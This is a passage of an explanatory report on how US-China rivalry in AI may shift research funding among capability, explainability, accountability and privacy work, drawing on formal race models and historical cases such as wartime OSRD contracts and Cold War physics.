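# How rivalry between major powers affects AI research priorities

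## What is the claim, and how would a shift in research show?

Great-power rivalry in artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and gain the economic and military advantages they expect those systems to bring. The two countries dominate the field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China.

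Many writers claim that this contest also changes what scientists study, drawing AI research towards more capable systems and away from explaining how those systems reach their answers, establishing who is responsible for the harm they do, and protecting the personal data they use. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) forecast that an all-out race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably "divert both time and resources from safety research". In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that investors already favour capability over explainability, and that rivalry is adding to this pressure because governments are starting to treat openness about a model's design as a security risk.

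Tran's examples are about products and disclosure, such as Tesla's choice of an opaque neural network for driving and the protection of trade secrets in the European Union's AI Act. They do not measure what researchers work on.

### The rivalry since 2017

- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
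- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American ones. A week later shares in Nvidia, the American chip designer, fell 17% in a day.
- July 2025: The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
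- May 2026: After Trump's visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- September 2026: At a summit in Washington the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
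- November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account, pledged closer cooperation on AI. The US government had tightened its chip controls only days before, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, a remark that appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

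The rivalry has not intensified steadily. In the same month as the Action Plan, the Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. Chinese officials then discouraged firms from buying it (Alleyne, 2025, *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*). Anyone who attributes a change in research to the rivalry therefore has to say which event they mean and allow for delay, since a grant can take years to produce papers.

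### A chain of four links

For rivalry to change research, four things have to happen in turn:

1. States see themselves as rivals in AI.
2. Governments and companies change what they reward.
3. Money, computing power and people move.
4. The mix of research changes.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

States have an obvious motive to see themselves as rivals if their officials accept the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). This doctrine holds that AI will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Any lead will then keep growing, giving the leading country overwhelming power over the rest and making second place close to worthless. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the language of an arms race has overtaken discussion of AI governance since 2022. But Rendall and colleagues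 doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence.

Rivalry might then change what governments reward. Bengio and colleagues write that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting them. This point is about safety rules, and it applies to research only if funders believe that research on explaining AI decisions or protecting privacy also slows AI down. They might not believe this, since an army that cannot tell why a system picked a target has its own reason to fund research on explaining AI decisions.

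A government that changes its research priorities may still fail to move the resources. Legislators can refuse the money, and companies own much of the computing power. A UN scientific panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Decisions by a few firms and officials could therefore shift a great deal of research, or block a shift that a government wants.

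Finally, researchers may carry on much as before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that US and Chinese researchers write papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. China became the United States' largest research partner in 2017 and still was when the paper appeared, more than two years after the first chip controls. Private donors can also fill gaps in government funding. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, found 120 safety papers that credited one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

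### The kinds of research

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Typical examples are a new version of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step during training, and a model design that learns from less data.

Explainability research tries to make a system's outputs understandable to people. Tran gives the example of image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. The classifiers had learned to rely on the snow. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal this if most of the wolves in the test pictures also stood in snow, but a method that marks the parts of the picture that drove the answer would. Interpretability research belongs to the same field but studies the model's internal workings, for instance by finding the units that respond to snow and seeing what happens when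 a researcher switches them off.

Accountability research covers auditing, finding bias and harm, and establishing who is responsible for them. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants in one Florida county went on to do. Among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. ProPublica did not need to know how COMPAS worked internally. Tran compares such checks with drug regulation, where officials rely on trials and monitoring without requiring a full account of why a drug works. Accountability research can therefore grow while explainability research shrinks.

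Data-protection research is work on limiting what systems collect, reveal or infer about people. In one branch, federated learning, several hospitals might train a shared model on their patients' scans, each on its own computers, and send only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator, who averages them. Researchers study how much accuracy is lost this way and whether the adjustments leak patient data. Another branch, differential privacy, adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record affects the result much. For any two data sets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any given result may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so adding or removing one person raises the probability of any result by at most 11%. A smaller ε protects people better but usually makes the result less accurate.

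That loss of accuracy gives a hurried developer a reason to skip differential privacy. Federated learning, by contrast, can let developers train on data that hospitals or banks would otherwise withhold, so a government that wants more capable AI might fund it.

"AI safety research" is a broader category, and different counts define it differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University includes any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers explainability and bias but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. The 2026 conference count is narrower. Interpretability is its largest safety topic, with 657 of 2,328 papers, but it puts papers on explainable AI and on fairness in separate classes. A study of why a credit model refused an applicant would therefore raise ETO's total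 but not the conference total. Neither total is a good measure of data protection research. Both can also rise because of work outside the three kinds of research said to lose out, such as training models to follow their users' intentions.

### How research can grow and still lose ground

The level of a kind of research is its absolute amount, in papers or money, and its share is its proportion of the total. Suppose a country's researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in a year, 100 of them on safety, and five years later the safety papers have doubled while all AI papers have tripled. The level of safety research has risen by 100 papers but its share has fallen from 10% to under 7%, so two observers could correctly report opposite trends.

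Neither observer has yet said anything about rivalry. For that they need the counterfactual, meaning what research would have looked like without it. Here are two possibilities, both invented:

| | All AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Five years later, as it happened | 3,000 | 200 | 6.7% |
| Five years later, no rivalry, slow growth | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
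| Five years later, no rivalry, fast growth | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |

If AI research would have grown slowly without the rivalry, the rivalry brought in new money, some of it reached safety, and the country has 50 more safety papers than it would have had. If commercial demand would have tripled AI research anyway, the country has 100 fewer safety papers because of the rivalry. The second case is called crowding out, where a rise in one kind of work causes a fall in another by taking its money, people or computing power. The published record is the same in both cases, so counting papers can't show which is true.

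Real figures have the same ambiguity. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety papers grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of all AI papers.

### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy documents | What a government wants others to think it values, and when its language changed | Whether any money followed |
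| Budget requests | What a government asked for | What the legislature granted |
| Enacted budgets | How much an agency may spend | How the agency divides the money, and whether it spends all of it |
| Grants | Which projects received money, and when | Which proposals reviewers turned down or nobody wrote, and whether applicants changed only their wording |
| Publications | What researchers finished and made public | Secret work, recent work, and the reasons for any change |
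| Staffing | Where organisations gain or lose people | Why people left, and what they work on now |

Budgets for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main public funder of university computer science, show how much these can differ. In its request for fiscal 2026, the White House named AI as one of three priorities for the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also asked Congress to cut the agency's whole budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Had Congress agreed, AI's share of NSF money could have risen while the amount for AI fell. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. Across science agencies, Congress rejected most of the deep cuts that the White House had proposed, Zhang (2026) reports in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed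 cuts*. Money that Congress provides can still go unspent. The administration declined to spend $234 million that Congress had set aside for NSF's large equipment and construction projects in fiscal 2025, according to AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026).

Publication counts miss unpublished research, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy. If companies and governments stopped publishing their capability research but kept publishing safety papers, the safety share of the literature would rise even if nobody changed what they work on. ETO leaves out non-public research and articles that appear only in Chinese. The conference count misses workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

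Staffing figures are easy to misread in the other direction. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this included most of the federal staff working on AI, including on AI safety. The loss of safety staff is not direct evidence for the claim, because the dismissals applied to probationary employees whatever their subject and also removed people who worked on AI capability.

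## Why might rivalry change what researchers work on?

A clear shift in budgets or papers would not by itself show that rivalry played a part, so it helps to know what incentives a race creates. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied these incentives with formal models. Most of the models are about how carefully a developer works, so applying them to researchers' choice of topics takes a further step.

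### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team could be a company or a country. The rules are these:

- Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and a maximum µ, which it cannot change.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
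- Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The number e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

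Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. It would go just below, since any further cut makes its own AI more dangerous for no gain. Its payoff from winning is therefore about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to the follower. So the follower undercuts the leader when

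s − d > (1 − e)s, or more simply s > d/e.

The leader can take precautions up to d/e without being overtaken, and it has no reason to take fewer because its payoff is s. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and d/e, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the follower would cut its own safety to win, because that would give it a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.675 for letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 1 and both teams' skills stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

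Some American officials and advisers talk as if enmity were close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

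### More teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2. In that range, skill matters more than recklessness, since a team can gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
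|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk in this model, and extra teams usually do. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams.

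If the team with the highest score is certain to win a race, ignorance of capabilities is always safest, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to drop precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck plays a part, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. Learning a rival's capability can then lower the risk, since states that discover they are far apart compete less. In this model, full information is safer than private information unless small leads come close to deciding the race. One of the paper's examples is the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

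This matters for research and diplomacy because studies that measure what AI systems can do are a source of such information. In both models, a study showing that bitter rivals are nearly level gives them a reason to cut precautions. Where luck plays a large part, though, the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues favour making capabilities public as a general rule, since a study may equally show that the rivals are far apart.

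### Races that end in restraint

Rival AI developers may hold back for the sake of safety if the danger is high enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At middling levels, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high enough, only holding back is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their newest systems, because a company that secretly races ahead can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United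 States and China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, modelled two states directly. Each either pauses work on superintelligence or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They allow losing control of the AI to be worse than losing to the rival, whereas Armstrong and colleagues make the two equally bad at full enmity. Four outcomes are possible:

- Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
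- Both race.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

As the harm from losing control of AI grows relative to the benefit of winning the race, pausing becomes the self-interested choice. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the harm they perceive. If so, research that showed the danger more clearly could weaken the incentive to race, although a government bent on winning would have little reason to fund it.

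*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an AI race needs outside regulation by simulating developers who tend to copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, the final prize is much larger than anything developers gain along the way, and those who finish together share it.

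Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each, v times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing it. Everyone is therefore better off being safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, with the same speed and risk. If the two kinds of opponent are equally common, safe behaviour earns on average a quarter of the prize, and unsafe behaviour earns three quarters of it multiplied by v(1 − p). Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3v).

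If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all gain from safety but drift into recklessness, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm, because the benefits of speed outweigh the setbacks. However, they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to other people, such as someone wrongly denied a loan by a carelessly built system. The result is therefore weak evidence against rules that protect outsiders.

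In longer races, where developers earn more along the way than from the final prize, safe behaviour usually wins. Developers' beliefs about a race's length may therefore matter as much as its actual length. In the journal version of *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues add that believing in a race can prompt actions that create one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can delay deploying a technology while they learn to use it more safely. If the rivals are bitterly hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard risks deploying technology it does not yet understand, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a smaller lead always means less safety. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology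 safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

### From careful developers to research topics

The models so far don't address what researchers study. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses how safe to be, but nobody can discover an easier way of being safe. A team that chose s = 0.2 might be skipping tests that already exist, with no effect on how many people work on new ones. Fudenberg and Koh let safety knowledge grow, but at a fixed rate that neither company controls. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the pace of safety learning as given and leaves investment in safety research to companion work.

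The economists Hopenhayn and Squintani argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) that competition puts too many researchers on "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return per researcher.

In a simple example, two researchers can each work on one of two problems, one worth 10 and the other worth 6. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50% chance of solving it. If both work independently on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it, since both fail a quarter of the time.

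- If they split up, the expected value is 5 + 3 = 8.
- If both take the problem worth 10, the expected value is 7.5.

Society does better if the two researchers work on different problems. But a researcher who joins the other on the more valuable problem can expect half of 7.5, or 3.75, compared with 3 from working alone on the problem worth 6. So both work on the more valuable problem. Part of the second researcher's gain comes from reducing the first researcher's chance of winning.

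Rivalry between states can cause crowding that would not otherwise occur. Suppose 7 of the first problem's value is its benefit to the world, and the remaining 3 is the advantage that solving it would give one country over another. Without the rivalry, joining the other researcher would be worth about 2.6, less than the 3 from working alone, so the two would spread out. The extra 3 from rivalry leads them to crowd together, but it is no gain to the world, because one country's advantage is the other's loss.

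This example fixes the number of researchers, so more work on one problem means less on the other. Real governments can train more scientists or attract them from other fields, in which case research on explaining AI could grow in absolute terms while losing share. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) suggests that newcomers also distort the choice of what to work on. Suppose a vaccine is worth 10, a quicker treatment is worth 6, and inventing either halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13 in total, and inventing the treatment first yields 6 + 5 = 11. But as more firms enter, each has less chance of winning whatever comes second, so each has more reason to pursue the quicker treatment. The paper estimates that 74% more firms should have worked on vaccines in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

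Explainability research can be quicker than improving a chatbot. Some methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind an answer are simple to build, while training a leading AI model takes huge amounts of money and computing power. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models firms that race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves. A more capable AI model is hard to build, but its owner can sell it or use it against a rival, whereas the benefit of showing that a sentencing tool is biased goes mostly to defendants.

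Leaving neglected problems for later has drawbacks, because switching between problems takes time and effort, and an AI system may already be making decisions about people before anyone audits it. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that it would be best for all researchers to solve the most valuable problem first and then move on if they could switch effortlessly and never duplicated one another's work.

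Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that patents do not stop researchers from crowding into the same problems, because patents reward whoever solves a problem without steering people towards neglected ones. They suggest subsidising less profitable or less feasible lines of work, through tools such as grants, prizes and university tenure. Public funders can therefore offset a race between companies, but less so if they also make winning their goal. This is a reason to look at public funding separately from corporate research.

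### Research that helps a state compete

The argument so far treats safety as a burden. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a compact version, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and the intensity of the rivalry. If alignment, meaning work to keep AI systems acting as people intend, slows the growth of capability, each country will do as little of it as it can. But where making a system safer also makes it more useful, rivalry gives countries a reason to do more.

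The model of Armstrong and colleagues subtracts a team's whole safety level from its score. Suppose research reduces this penalty to a fraction k of the safety level. To win, the follower must now choose a safety level below s − d/k, and the same steps as before put the leader's safety at d/(ke), again with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, halving the penalty raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. For the leader this is as good as doubling its lead, so even a team in a ruthless race has reason to fund research that reduces the penalty.

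Some explainability research helps engineers fix models. Exposing a classifier's reliance on snow, for example, is the first step to correcting it, and engineers who understand a model's inner workings have a better chance of repairing it.

The case is stronger still for robustness research, which aims to keep a system working when conditions differ from those of its training or when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs. An opponent in war would have strong reason to use such inputs, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that the most advanced systems are vulnerable to them. Security research aims to protect models from theft and hijacking. Rendall and colleagues also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any national lead in AI short-lived. A country that shares this view would expect to gain little from spending more on capability unless it also protected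 the results.

Rivalry might therefore increase some research that is classed as safety work without making the world safer. If a government fields a weapon only because researchers now understand it better, that is the kind of offsetting effect Stafford and colleagues describe. More interpretability papers would not by themselves refute the fear that competition leads to recklessness.

By contrast, Tran argues that rivalry also discourages explainability. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act contained strict requirements for interpretability and explainability in high-risk systems, and Tran attributes their weakening partly to pressure to stay competitive.

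The two positions are compatible because they concern explanations for different audiences. A developer may want to know exactly why its model failed but refuse to tell customers, courts or foreign governments. Rivalry would then favour explanations for the people who build and operate a system and discourage explanations for the people it affects.

### Research that constrains a state

A government that wants to win has less reason to support research on accountability to outsiders. An audit of a hiring tool, for example, may find that the tool should not be used, and the people the audit protects are mostly not competing in the race. The payoffs in *Racing to the Precipice* leave these people out, so a system that works as its owner intended counts as a success even if it treats one group of citizens unfairly.

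Research on AI audits also depends on law, since companies pay for audits partly because regulators require them or might do so. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, equating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Leading companies used that language when the US government asked for views on its AI Action Plan. Google, for example, said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. If the argument succeeds, demand for auditors should shrink, which would weaken one reason to develop better audits. Public funding could still keep the research going.

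Rivalry makes limits on data vulnerable because a country that restricts what its developers may collect gives up training material that a rival without the same rules can still use. Research into collecting less data, or deleting what a company already holds, makes those limits workable, so it offers little to a country trying to move quickly. But rivalry could benefit federated learning and other methods that let developers use data they otherwise couldn't, even while support for research on privacy as a right declines.

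The result is a prediction that separates work by whether it helps a state compete or constrains it:

| Kind of research | What a government in a race gets from it | Expected effect of stronger rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability for developers and operators | Faults found and repaired sooner | Holds up or grows |
| Robustness | Systems that work in bad conditions and under attack | Holds up or grows |
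| Security | Protection against theft and sabotage | Grows |
| Explanations for people whom a decision affects | Little, and sometimes unwelcome disclosure | Loses share |
| Audits for bias and harm to the public | Little, and sometimes a reason to stop | Loses share |
| Limits on collecting and keeping data | Less training data | Loses share |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies that unlock data | More training data | Holds up or grows |

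These expectations are relative to a world without the rivalry, so a field that "loses share" may still publish more papers every year. They also depend on what governments believe. An official who thinks that biased systems will reduce public trust in the state, or make its AI harder to sell abroad, could see audits as a way to help win the rivalry.

The evidence could contradict the prediction in two ways. If interpretability, robustness and security also lose ground, the view that a race crowds out all caution will look more plausible. If audits and data protection keep their share as rivalry intensifies, either governments value them for other reasons or rivalry is not influencing the people who choose research topics.

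The top half of the table is easier to satisfy, because companies selling to banks and hospitals also want AI that works reliably and resists attack. Ordinary commerce would probably increase that research with or without China. If a gap in government funding opened between the two kinds of work after a particular government decision, commerce would be a weaker explanation.

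## What did earlier races between states do to science?

If rivalry favours research that helps a state compete rather than research that constrains it, earlier rivalries should show the same pattern. The Second World War and the Cold War are the best cases to study, since governments spent heavily on science in both, and economists and historians have had decades to trace the results. But researchers may not follow the funding, so it helps to know first how far money can change what they work on.

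### Wartime contracts and American invention

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt set up a weapons research committee, which grew the next year into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By 1945 it had signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work ranged from radar and rockets to mass-produced penicillin. At the height of the war, government-funded research produced nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

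Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the contracts of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) from archives and matched them to patents. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that OSRD funded, then compared patenting before and after the war. Clusters that later received OSRD money and clusters that did not had followed parallel trends before the war, so the office does not seem simply to have picked places that were already pulling ahead.

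- By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD money.
- A doubling of the OSRD share went with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels.
- In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of American radar research, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. It then fell back briefly, and by 1960 it stood at ten times its pre-war level.

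The office closed after the war, but its effects lasted. Gross and Sampat ruled out two explanations, patents by the wartime contractors and further government research in the same places. Their evidence suggests that the funded clusters' growth was self-reinforcing, as companies moved in, new ones started there, and inventors increasingly built on their neighbours' patents.

A cluster can grow without changing what a whole country invents, so Gross and Sampat also compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France, technology by technology. After the war, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily grew over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. This comparison controls for the general post-war growth of American patenting and any worldwide interest in electronics. It doesn't control for any wartime damage that fell unevenly across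 industries, for example by hitting French electronics harder than other French industries. Because Britain also had its own radar programme, the figure measures how much further American patenting shifted, not the war's whole effect on technology.

Gross and Sampat conclude that wartime research permanently shifted American invention towards electronics and communications. This is strong evidence that a contest between states can redirect research and that the change can outlast the contest. It is weaker evidence about what happens to other research. The study measures relative growth in patents, so it can't distinguish technologies that shrank from those that grew more slowly, and it misses work that isn't patented, such as audits and findings of harm. Senator Harley Kilgore, a critic of OSRD at the time, believed that its approach concentrated the benefits of federal money in a few research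 fields, institutions and regions.

### The cost of moving one scientist

Unlike OSRD, an enormous wartime programme, ordinary grants have to attract scientists who are free to ignore them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much it costs to attract them at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children.

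In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared applicants to NIH funding competitions whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Simply comparing winners with losers would mislead, because better scientists win more often. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic that the agency wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

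Myers then studied who applied, because a scientist's decision whether to enter a competition far from their previous work shows whether they think the money is worth the trouble of changing. From these decisions, the money on offer, and the distance between each topic and each scientist's earlier papers, he estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%. A change of that size is common in his data, but the sum is much larger than the NIH pays under any of its usual grants. An earlier version of his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a small change would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

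In the published paper, Myers finds that the added expense of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. But his results suggest that a new government priority may not quickly pull established researchers off their old subjects. By his estimates, a funder that announced a few million dollars for AI weapons would mostly attract people already working on something similar.

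A government can also change a field by paying for newcomers, without persuading anyone to switch. American physics after Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows this more clearly than most cases because the date of the shock is known. President Dwight Eisenhower had cut military research spending in 1953, and universities scaled down their programmes. American universities awarded between 500 and 600 physics doctorates a year through the 1950s, according to a history published by Optica, the scientific society for optics. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the administration raised spending on physics and engineering for fear of falling behind.

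In a lecture at MIT, the historian of physics David Kaiser (2020) showed that the number of physics doctorates took off after the Second World War and that the number of departments offering them doubled. A growing population of young people could not explain this, since the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 was falling. Nearly every field grew after the war, but physics doctorates grew twice as fast as those in all other fields combined.

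### Did military money change physics?

Since Paul Forman published *Behind Quantum Electronics* in 1987, historians have disagreed about whether all this money changed the content of physics or only its size. By Kaiser's account, Forman found that funding for basic research in American physics grew by a factor of 25 in the 15 years from the eve of the war. In 1949, agencies tied to defence provided 96% of the money for such research at universities. In 1954 they provided 98%, although the United States had founded the civilian National Science Foundation in the meantime.

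Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission among the defence agencies because, though nominally civilian, it ran the nuclear weapons complex. It also paid for most of the great particle accelerators. Forman used physicists' dependence on defence funding and the history of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, to argue that the military had turned physicists towards devices and techniques it could use. Stuart Leslie later made a related argument about MIT and Stanford. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie described new university-run laboratories for air defence, nuclear weapons and electronic countermeasures, and wrote that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science".

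Three years after Forman, Daniel Kevles agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American science but drew a different conclusion. In *Cold war and hot physics*, he argued that their patronage had diversified physics, supporting particle physics as well as microelectronics, which had direct military uses. He also emphasised that physicists influenced the state in turn. They gained access to the White House through a science advisory committee created in 1951 and helped to speed up the missile programme. On this view, scientists kept much of their intellectual independence and helped decide what the state wanted.

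Forman's and Kevles's evidence leaves open how much military funding changed what physicists studied, since neither historian could observe American physics without the Cold War. Forman's percentages show who paid, but an agency that pays nearly every bill may still let researchers choose their subjects. The Office of Naval Research spent half of its research and development money on nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*. Kevles's evidence is also inconclusive, because a branch of physics can flourish and still get a smaller share than physicists would have given it themselves.

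Joan Lisa Bromberg (2006) later tested the argument on individual scientists in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*. She examined the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields on which the case for distortion mainly rests, and found that those who worked on military devices pursued fundamental questions at the same time. This weakens the claim that device work replaced fundamental work, at least for the scientists she studied, but we can't tell from her study what they would have done with the time they spent on devices.

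The origin of nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behaviour of the material it passes through, offers some support to both sides. In the early 1960s, consultants to the Institute for Defense Analyses, among them Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes, studied whether lasers could destroy incoming missiles. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018) describes how their work launched the new field, for which Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize. The military set the question, as Forman would expect, and the research produced basic science of lasting value.

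Funding also influenced scientists' conclusions less than their choice of topics. In *Introduction*, an opening essay to a set of papers on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) write that the source and amount of funding did not determine the results, which sometimes went against the funders' wishes. Their examples include a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Peace studies also adopted mathematical tools that researchers had developed to study war. This suggests that an army that funds research on explaining its AI systems may receive some explanations it did not want, provided that the researchers can publish them.

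### Nuclear tests and the growth of seismology

Seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground, is the main counterexample to the idea that rivalry reduces funding for cautious research. It was a small academic field with little money in the 1950s. Kai-Henrik Barth's history *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) traces how the Cold War need to detect Soviet nuclear tests made it well funded.

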